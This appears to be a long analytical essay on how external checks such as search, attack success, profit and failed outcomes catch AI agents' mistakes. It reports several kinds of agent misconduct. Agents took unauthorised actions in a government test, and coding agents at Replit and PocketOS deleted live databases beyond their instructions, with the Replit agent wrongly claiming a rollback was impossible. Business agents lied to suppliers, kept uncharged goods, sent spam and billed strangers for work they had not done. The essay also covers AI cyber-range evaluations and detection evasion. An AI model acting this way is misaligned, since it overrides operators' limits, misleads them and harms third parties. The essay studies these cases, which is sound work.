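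On easier material, search leaves few errors. OpenAI had seven models from the GPT-5 generation and earlier write biographies. Without browsing, their error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. With browsing, OpenAI measured rates between 1.0% and 5.7% for five of them. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search answers about 95% of SimpleQA correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the reference answers are wrong. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better on the hard questions too.

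Search works well in these cases because the fact is stable, many pages state it, and the model only has to find a name or date that matches. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports lower accuracy when the match is less exact. Four leading models with web search answered more than 90% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 22 percentage points when they had to write the answers themselves. They also did worse when a question contained a false premise. A query that repeats the premise tends to find pages that share it.

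### Copied, generated and planted pages

A model can read a page correctly and still be misled, because the page may be wrong. Checking that several sources agree helps only if the sources are independent. Suppose a page has a 10% chance of containing a certain error. Three pages that got their information separately will all contain it one time in 1,000. If two of them copied the third, all three will contain it one time in ten. The model has to trace where each page got its information to distinguish the two cases, because the search results look the same in both.

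Text written by language models makes such copying more common and harder to trace. A new book about AI and truth contained several false or misattributed quotations invented by AI tools, its author acknowledged in May 2026. Someone who searches for one of those quotations may find the book and take it as confirmation.

A planted page is worse, because its author chooses the error and can publish it on several sites under different names. The model may then carry out step 5 correctly and still repeat a false claim, because the page does support it. A citation test like the one by Onweller and colleagues would count this citation as correct, so a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model can avoid this error.

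Contested scientific questions cause trouble even without dishonesty, because agents can usually find a real paper for either side. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes claims supported by one text from claims supported by the wider scientific literature. A cited paper may be outdated or disputed, or the agent may have picked it because it agreed with the draft.

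### Cross-checking against the wider literature

Defenders of search can reply that these faults come from shallow checking, and that a checker should read whole documents and compare several. Huang and colleagues built such a checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the report for context, searches for a range of relevant documents, looks in each one for answers to detailed questions, and searches again if it finds too little evidence. They tested it on 621 claims from research reports, including some they had deliberately made false.

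| Checker | Verdicts correct | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 56% | 41% | about 20% |
| GPT Researcher (a general research agent) | 69% | 99% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83% | 88% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87% | 92% | about 20% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Huang and colleagues report. About 61% of the claims were supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would have been right more often than SAFE.

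Reading whole documents helps, but almost all of the improvement over SAFE comes from accepting more correct claims. SAFE rejected most of these because it could not find the evidence in short extracts, whereas DeepFact-Eval can. DeepFact-Eval still accepts between a fifth and a quarter of the unsupported claims, about the same share as SAFE, and these errors are more harmful than rejecting correct claims. The rate may be lower on ordinary mistakes, since many of the false claims were subtle alterations of true ones.

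The test also favours DeepFact-Eval somewhat, because human experts had revised the reference verdicts partly in response to its objections. On two older collections of claims, its verdicts matched the existing labels 85% and 82% of the time, and many of the mismatches turned out to come from faults or ambiguities in the labels.

Such checking is expensive. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%.

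Simpler changes to how agents handle sources have helped less. Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent in AI-Q to avoid information without a citation, and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

Human experts are not a reliable fallback either. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, including 143 hidden test claims already known to be true or false. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Of the 143, 120 were false and 23 were true, so at least 33 of the 56 errors were false claims accepted as true.

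The specialists did much better when judging someone else's evidence. When an agent disagreed with the recorded verdict, it had to submit its reasons, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, 90.9% of the verdicts were correct. In the first round, agents that were right persuaded the specialists to correct 32 errors, and agents that were wrong misled them only four times. But specialists reviewed a claim only if an agent disagreed with the verdict. In 16 cases the specialist and the first agent were both wrong, and that round corrected none of those errors.

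## Attacks on simulated computer networks

An agent that attacks a computer gets unusually clear feedback. A login works or fails, a program crashes or keeps running, and the agent either reaches a protected file or doesn't. The agent can tell from the target's behaviour whether an attack worked, while a fact-checking agent has to judge whether a web page supports a claim. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that automated tools handle this kind of signal well, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

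These checks also depend less than a test suite does on someone's written definition of correct behavior, which can be wrong. A password that opens an account works, whatever anyone intended. The checks can still mislead an agent, because many crashes are useless to an attacker and an easy login may lead to a decoy set up to catch intruders.

### What a test network measures

Capture-the-flag exercises hide a piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system. A model passes by producing the flag, which it is unlikely to guess. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for that Anthropic model on expert-level exercises in April 2026. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

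Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack can take dozens of steps across several machines. The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent works alone towards a goal such as finding protected data. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack on it has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

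Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A later version finished in six of ten, according to The Decoder. If the steps were independent and equally hard, three in ten would correspond to a 96% chance of getting through each step, and six in ten to 98%. Finishing a range therefore depends on being able to keep finding a useful next step for hours and recover when one fails. The Last Ones did not test stealth, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

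Reaching the target also doesn't show that the agent stayed within the rules. In July 2026 the institute ran a test with open internet access, and agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

### Results on the hardest network

The designers of The Last Ones left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, doesn't have one. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and it follows many standard defensive practices. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

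The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and many headlines used these figures. Twelve successes out of 12 do not prove that the model never fails, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

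The conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions. Zero Energy had automatic security controls, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The next version of the range will test breaking in and moving around inside as separate tasks.

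It is harder to tell how other conditions affected the result. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because it shows only what the models did on this network.

The result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical". OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a general goal. What counts as "hardened" is debatable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation, reports that the model found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The extra starting access in Zero Energy may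 explain some of the difference.

### The same feedback for every model

All three models attacked the same network and received the same kind of feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every time, so feedback alone cannot explain why the Astra models succeeded. They must have proposed better actions or made better use of the results. Sol's failures resemble GPT-4's in disguised Blocksworld, where GPT-4 produced so few correct plans that even a perfect checker had almost none to accept.

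The institute's account of the successful runs fits this explanation. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. This is hard to explain as approximate retrieval, because nobody had planted a route that a model might recognise, and the models could not look one up. Individual weaknesses may have resembled published ones, but the models had to work out how to get through this network.

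The feedback still matters, because an attacker who doesn't know what is on a network cannot plan the whole attack in advance and has to test even the best hypothesis. But the institute did not run the models without feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the feedback's contribution from the models'.

Sol's score may also understate how close it was to succeeding. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On Irregular's short exercises, Sol averaged 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in both. Such gaps grow over a long task, because a model with an 85% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish less than 1% of the time. A moderate improvement in individual skills could therefore be enough for a model that always failed a long task to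 complete it every time.

### When defenders are watching

A failed attempt on an unwatched network wastes only time and computation, but on a network with active defenders it may set off an alarm, and the defenders may then fix the vulnerability or block the attacker.

Suppose each attempt at a step works with probability $p$, and each failed attempt exposes the attacker with probability $d$. An attempt can succeed, fail and expose the attacker, or fail unnoticed, in which case the attacker tries again. The chance of eventually succeeding before exposure is

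$$\frac{p}{p+d(1-p)}$$

This has the same form as Iyengar's ceiling for an imperfect verifier, with the risk of exposure in place of the rate at which wrong answers pass. If nobody is watching, $d$ is 0 and enough retries always succeed. The next table shows what happens when one failure in five exposes the attacker:

| Chance that one attempt works | One step completed before exposure | Ten such steps in a row |
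|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | less than one in a million |
| 50% | 83% | 16% |
| 95% | 99% | 90% |

Monitoring a network thus stops an attacker who relies on many poor guesses, but it does little against one who is nearly always right. Real attacks are more complicated, because defenders may also notice successful steps, and a careful attacker can choose actions that are harder to detect. The Zero Energy results don't provide a value for $d$, because the test had no defenders who could detect the models.

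Avoiding detection seems to be a separate skill, and the newer model is barely better at it. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tests, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The models may therefore have improved less against a good security team than they have on unwatched networks.

Direct tests with active defenders are still rare. In one set of 20 experiments, AI attackers faced AI defenders equipped with ordinary monitoring software on two simulated networks. On the company network, the attackers took over between two and 12 machines in all ten experiments. On the military network, the defenders held out or reached a stalemate in all ten. The outcome did not depend on which of two models defended or which known hacking group the attackers imitated. Luck can't explain such a consistent split, but the two networks differ in many ways, and the experiments do not show which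 difference mattered. Active defenders also do not guarantee protection, because in eight of the ten company experiments the attackers used the defenders' own management software against them.

An attacker who is detected can also move to another victim, which is nearly as good for the attacker as retrying the first one without penalty. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that skilled human labour used to be too scarce for tailored attacks on ordinary targets. Agents can try thousands of targets, which is profitable even at a low success rate. If an attempt cost $168 and one in 100 worked, each success would cost about $16,800, far less than many companies' data is worth.

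Attacks outside the laboratory have so far needed less skill than Zero Energy did. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the rise to ready-made attack software combined with cheap models, which make attackers faster and more persistent.

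### False bug reports to the curl project

Clear checks are useful only to people who run them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, learned this from their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the bounty started in April 2019 and its last day was 31 January 2026.

The maintainers ended it because of a flood of false reports written by language models. Hackaday (2026) describes the reports as long and alarming, some with exploits that appeared to work. A model produced each one in seconds, but a developer who knew the code needed far longer to establish that the supposed flaw didn't exist.

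This is unsustainable. If one report in 20 is real and each takes two hours to check, the maintainers spend 40 hours for every real flaw, while the submitter spends almost no time and might win a reward. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, tried requiring people to declare their use of AI, but according to LWN they stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users opened new accounts. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for encouraging people to make up problems.

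The people who sent the false reports could have tested their claims first, because curl's code is public and anyone can build it and try an exploit. They evidently had not done so, or had not understood the result, and they left somebody else to check the model's guess.

A report is much easier to handle if it includes a demonstration that the maintainers can run. Software can build curl, run the demonstration in isolation and discard the report if nothing happens. In the example above, a developer might then have to read only one or two of the 20 reports. Somebody still has to examine those, because a demonstration can crash through a mistake in its own code, or misuse curl in a way that no real program would. An exploit has to run and the fault has to be in curl, so the text of an exploit is not enough, as Hackaday's examples show.

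AI can also help find real flaws. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Stenberg later wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that false reports had not been a problem since March, although almost every report now involved AI to some degree. By then the project had stopped paying rewards and models had improved, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

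### Finding and repairing flaws

Defenders can use an attacker's checks on their own systems. During a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute had several models look for mistakes in the settings of a staging version of its research platform, a copy used to test changes before they reach the real system. The institute found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

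A demonstration that exposes a flaw can also help test the repair. It should work before the repair and fail afterwards, and the program's ordinary tests should still pass. Software makers already use AI to help find and fix flaws on a large scale. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

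The defender's full task is harder to check than the attacker's. A successful login proves that the attacker has found a way in, but the defender has to show that no way in exists, which even a thousand failed logins can't prove. Claims that a Blocksworld puzzle has no solution are hard to check for the same reason. Machine-checked proofs can rule out certain faults in software, but not every way into a network.

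Defenders also have to act on systems that people are using. A failed attack may change nothing, but a faulty patch can cut off a company's remote access, and a new firewall rule can stop part of its business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each such action and take responsibility for it. The NCSC suggests deciding how far to automate a defensive action based on its reach, its impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether the action can be reversed.

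## Real-world outcomes: a shop run by a model and a deleted database

When an agent runs a business, its income provides a check that nobody has to write. Defenders of agents have this kind of feedback in mind when they argue that real-world results will expose an agent's mistakes. But a month's profit depends on hundreds of decisions, so it gives slower and less specific feedback than a login attempt, which an attacker can see succeed or fail within seconds. Some mistakes, such as deleting a company's database, also do their damage before the agent gets any feedback.

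### An office shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and email wholesalers, though Andon Labs secretly played the wholesalers and also restocked the shop.

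The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

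Better feedback would not have fixed everything. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of the customers. The criticism was correct and identified the faulty decision, which a bank balance cannot do. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

### Learning from profit

A failed unit test usually points to a particular function. A shop's monthly profit is a single number, and 20 yes-or-no decisions that affect it can combine in more than a million ways. The owner can't tell from that number which decisions to change.

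Random variation in sales makes this harder. Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 cans a day, and a higher price would lower the average to 18. Daily sales typically vary by four or five cans through chance alone. The shop would have to try each price for about 38 days before the expected difference was twice its standard error, a measure of how much chance affects the comparison. Trying both prices would take about 76 days, longer than the first phase of Project Vend, and the weather or season may change in that time.

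Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem by comparing many attempts at the same task. An agent running a real shop has only one attempt, so it never finds out what would have happened at a different price.

A shop can catch some business mistakes without statistics, though. If it buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60, it loses $20, and anyone who can see both prices can prevent the sale.

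### The second phase

Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a more successful shop. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had changed the model, first to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, but it had also rewritten the instructions and added tools. Meanwhile, employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts, and Andon Labs had bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to profit from tungsten cubes. The accounts therefore don't establish how much each change contributed.

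Several of the new tools let Claudius check a sale before committing to it. The inventory system showed what the shop had paid for each item, a web browser let Claudius look up current prices, and payment links let it collect money before ordering. Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The company says this raised prices and lengthened waits but made Claudius's promises more realistic. It judges such procedures to be among the most useful changes, though it did not run the same model without them for comparison.

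Supervision by another agent worked less well. Anthropic put a model named Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius, and discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of a sale. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

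The experiment has since grown into AI-run stores and cafes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

### Simulated years with the same tools

A simulation can isolate the model's contribution by keeping the tools fixed. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the final bank balance. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and pay $2 a day for the location. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

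Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average balances as of 24 September:

| Model | Gain or loss on the $500 start | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$15,015 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +$13,928 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +$10,682 | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | +$10,037 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$9,119 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +$8,735 | $9,235 |
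| Claude Fable 5.1 | +$4,922 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | −$465 | $35 |

In the simulated business, Grok 4.3 lost most of its starting money, while Grok 4.7 made about $10,000. Better models therefore explain much of the progress there, however much tools helped in the office shop. Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools steadily all year and get good prices from suppliers.

Smaller differences are less certain even after several full years of trading. Claude Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than its predecessor, Opus 5, but the leaderboard lists a spread of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5 alone. An agent partway through its only run has far less evidence than this about whether a change of strategy helped.

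A model's general strength doesn't guarantee a good score. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the model recognised the test and recalled the paper describing it. When a supplier went bankrupt, Fable suspected a trap and placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices.

Dishonesty also raised the bank balance, so an agent that learned from its balance alone would learn to lie more. In one run, Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and was refused. It then told a competitor that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the competitor matched them. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it had not been charged for. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had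 made up the number on purpose.

### Real businesses over three days

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a test with real customers, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses of their own devising, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
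|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing ranked first. Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). A business that barely advertises also gets little data that could correct the pessimism.

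The models that did advertise could not learn much in 77 hours either. About 1.7% of the clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Even at 4%, a website has a 13% chance of making no sales from its first 50 visitors, and at 1.7% the chance rises to 42%. An agent that dropped every product with no sales after 50 visitors would therefore drop some good ones, but if it kept advertising them all, it would spend money on bad ones. The losses do not include the cost of running the models.

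In a trial three months earlier, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers' posts and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if a stranger had paid one first, the model's balance would have risen as it would for honest work.

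### The Replit deletion

Most mistakes take a long time to show up in profit, but deleting a database is an obvious mistake at once. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business network SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a written instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". It deleted the application's live database without showing him anything.

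The agent later called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgement and wrote that it had "panicked". This account is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour, like its plans, can be plausible but wrong.

The agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was therefore impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and in a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

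Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to NDTV, he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases is the strongest of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

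### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company was using Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging copy of the system when a login credential failed to match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

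To do so, the agent searched the company's files and found an access token, which works like a password for software. According to bubbles.town, PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete live data. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The volume held the production database and its recent backups, so a single command deleted both.

PocketOS was out of service for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The company eventually got its data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, which cautions that some of the details come from the agent's own account. In that account, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

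Neither incident shows how often agents make such mistakes, or whether they make them more often than human programmers, who also delete databases by accident. In both cases the outcome was a clear check on the agent's work, but it came too late to prevent the damage.

### Forgiving worlds

Kambhampati argues that trial and error works in forgiving worlds, where an agent can return to any state it has left. Blocksworld is one, because every stacking move can be undone by unstacking. No legal action can put the goal out of reach, and even an agent that moved blocks at random would get there eventually. Sokoban is less forgiving because the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box in a corner stays there, and the player may be able to keep making legal moves long after winning has become impossible.

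Most real work falls in between. A shop can change a bad price the next day, and the money it has already lost doesn't matter much until it goes bankrupt. But an agent can't unsend an email, and the arithmetic of retries doesn't apply to such actions because it assumes that the system can undo a bad step. If an agent tries 100 unfamiliar actions and each has a 1% chance of doing permanent harm, it has only a 37% chance of causing none.

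Kambhampati's warning against confusing acting with planning applies here too. The PocketOS agent found a token and wrote a valid command, which Railway's software accepted. In PDDL terms, the action's preconditions held. But the agent apparently hadn't worked out the action's effects, which were to delete the live database and its backups. A plan checker such as VAL could have caught the mistake only if somebody had described those effects to it.

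### Copies, backups and approval

One remedy is to let the agent practise in a copy of the system, where mistakes do no damage. Somebody has to know which differences between the copy and the real system matter, and make sure that actions in the copy can't affect the real one. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token let the agent reach live data from it. Simulated businesses are also imperfect copies. Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a simulation and ordered cautiously there, but it was the only model to sell steadily to real customers.

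Backups require less foresight, because nobody has to predict which mistake the agent will make. They only have to be stored where the same mistake can't reach them, which was not the case at PocketOS. Replit's rollback restored Lemkin's data, even though the agent had said a rollback couldn't. But a backup can restore only what it has a copy of, so it could not have recalled the 2,797 spam emails that the agents sent in the Bottleneck Labs trial.

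Requiring approval before execution can stop any kind of action if the software enforces the requirement. Lemkin's agent ignored an instruction to show its changes before making them. Claudius, by contrast, had no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

The approver must also understand the consequences. An Anthropic employee proposed that Claudius agree now on a price for onions to be delivered in January. Both Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Asking Cash for approval gave no protection, because Cash didn't know about the law either. A person who has to approve hundreds of routine actions may instead miss a dangerous one through inattention.

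After the PocketOS deletion, Railway added a delay before deletions take effect, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. With the delay, a check made after a deletion request can still prevent data loss, but only if someone notices the mistake before the delay ends.

The evidence for these measures comes mainly from accidents in which they were missing or incomplete. Having the agent check its own actions first has better experimental support.

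### Looking for evidence against an action

Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, start from the observation that a wrong action can pass every check that asks whether it is right. Suppose an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. Their system, BlackSwan, makes the agent look for evidence against each action:

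1. The model proposes an action. If the action only reads information, the software runs it. If it would change something, the software holds it back.
2. The model writes down what the action should achieve.
3. Before looking at anything new, it lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong. Each suspicion has to concern a particular part of the proposed code.
4. It tests the suspicions with actions that only read information, and marks each one as true, false or unresolved.
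5. If any suspicion is true, the software withholds the action and the model drafts another. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The main test used AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with fictitious users. The table shows how many of its 417 harder tasks the model Qwen3.5-27B completed, with and without intermediate reasoning text:

| Method | With reasoning text | Without |
|---|---|---|
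| No check before acting | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| Advice collected from earlier tasks | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| Looking for evidence that the action is right | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

The paper that introduced the method of looking for supporting evidence had reported a higher score, 69.8%, but BlackSwan scored 14.9 percentage points above that. BlackSwan also raised the success rate in a simulated online shop from 38.1% to 50.8%.

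This strong result is hard to reconcile with a blanket claim that models cannot check their own work. Unlike in the self-critique that failed on puzzles, the agent could look up facts it hadn't considered when it proposed the action. Oh and colleagues also found that asking how an action could be wrong, instead of what had to be true for it to be right, raised the score by 5.6 points when the model listed its doubts before looking at the evidence, but by only 0.1 points when it formed them while looking. A model that lists its doubts first cannot limit them to those the evidence easily rules out.

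BlackSwan completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as an agent without checks on three of the four models tested, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the computing cost. The gain was smaller for the strongest model, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose completion rate rose from 77.5% to 83.5%. The study did not include the leading commercial models.

BlackSwan also can't examine an action that the agent never proposes, and the most common error was forgetting a required change. It catches some of these omissions when the agent tries to finish. It rejected the final action in 20.7% of failed tasks, compared with 2.9% of successful ones.

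This remedy depends more than the others on the model's own knowledge. Somebody must tell the software which actions change things, but the model has to think of what might go wrong. At PocketOS, the model would have needed to suspect that the volume held live data or the backups, and it could probably have checked with a read-only query. An agent that didn't think of this possibility would have passed the check and deleted the volume.

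Another weakness is that BlackSwan lets an action go ahead when the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a doubt about it, since some doubts depend on what happens when the action runs. That is reasonable if the agent can reverse the action, but before a permanent deletion it is safer to stop and ask a person.

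## The safety argument that rests on planning limits

Some researchers find it reassuring that language models have trouble making and checking plans. Outside checks matter to this argument because feedback that helps an agent finish a useful task can also help it finish a harmful one.

### Saba's argument

Walid Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, gives an unusually explicit version. Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, leaves out the harm people do by misusing a tool, such as a knife, and asks whether a machine could decide on harm and bring it about. His argument runs roughly as follows:

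1. To cause harm, a system must devise a plan for causing it.
2. The plan consists of subgoals.
3. Before the system moves to the next subgoal, it must know that it has achieved the current one.
4. To know that, it must know what is true now that was not true before.
5. A language model cannot decide what is true.
6. So a language model cannot cause harm.

Saba adds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so they cannot decide to harm anyone. He concludes that they are harmless unless people foolishly trust what they write.

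Steps 2 to 5 are not specific to harm. If "cause harm" is replaced by "fix a bug", the same steps imply that no language model can make a multi-stage repair. Agents make such repairs every day, so at least one premise must be false for agents, most likely step 5. Saba was writing about "passive" models, which produce text and get no feedback on its effects, whereas an agent's software carries out the requested action and returns the result to the model.

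Step 1 is doubtful too. The PocketOS agent destroyed a company's database while trying to fix a login problem, with no plan to harm anybody. A person can also give an agent a harmful goal. Saba can reasonably leave misuse out of his question, but then we can learn little from his answer about how dangerous these systems are in practice.

### Error codes and bank balances

When a command finishes, the operating system returns a number called an exit code. Zero normally means success, and any other number means an error. An agent installing a program can check the installer's exit code. If it is zero, the agent moves on to its next subgoal. Otherwise, it reads the error message and tries something else. An agent that has to obtain money can compare an account balance before and after it acts.

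A defender of Saba could reply that an agent can receive a signal of success without knowing whether it succeeded. An installer can finish normally after installing the wrong version, and a balance can rise because an unrelated payment arrived. Someone who understands money would ask where it came from. This objection fairly describes some real failures, including that of the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" and waited 81 turns for a reply.

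But a thermostat doesn't know what heat is, and it still keeps a room at 20 degrees. Whether the room gets warm depends on how reliably the switch follows the temperature. The same goes for a plan. Suppose an agent has 20 subgoals, achieves each with a probability of 50% per attempt, and moves on as soon as a signal reports success. The signal always reports a real success, but sometimes reports success after a failure:

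| Failures that the signal reports as successes | Chance that all 20 subgoals are really achieved |
|---|---|
| All of them (no useful signal) | about one in a million |
| 20% | 3% |
| 1% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that the agent can keep trying, and it doesn't involve beliefs or understanding. Saba's argument therefore requires only that the available signals be too poor for the agent to correct its plan reliably. This is true of only some tasks, so it can't support a conclusion about what language models can never do.

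### LeCun's position

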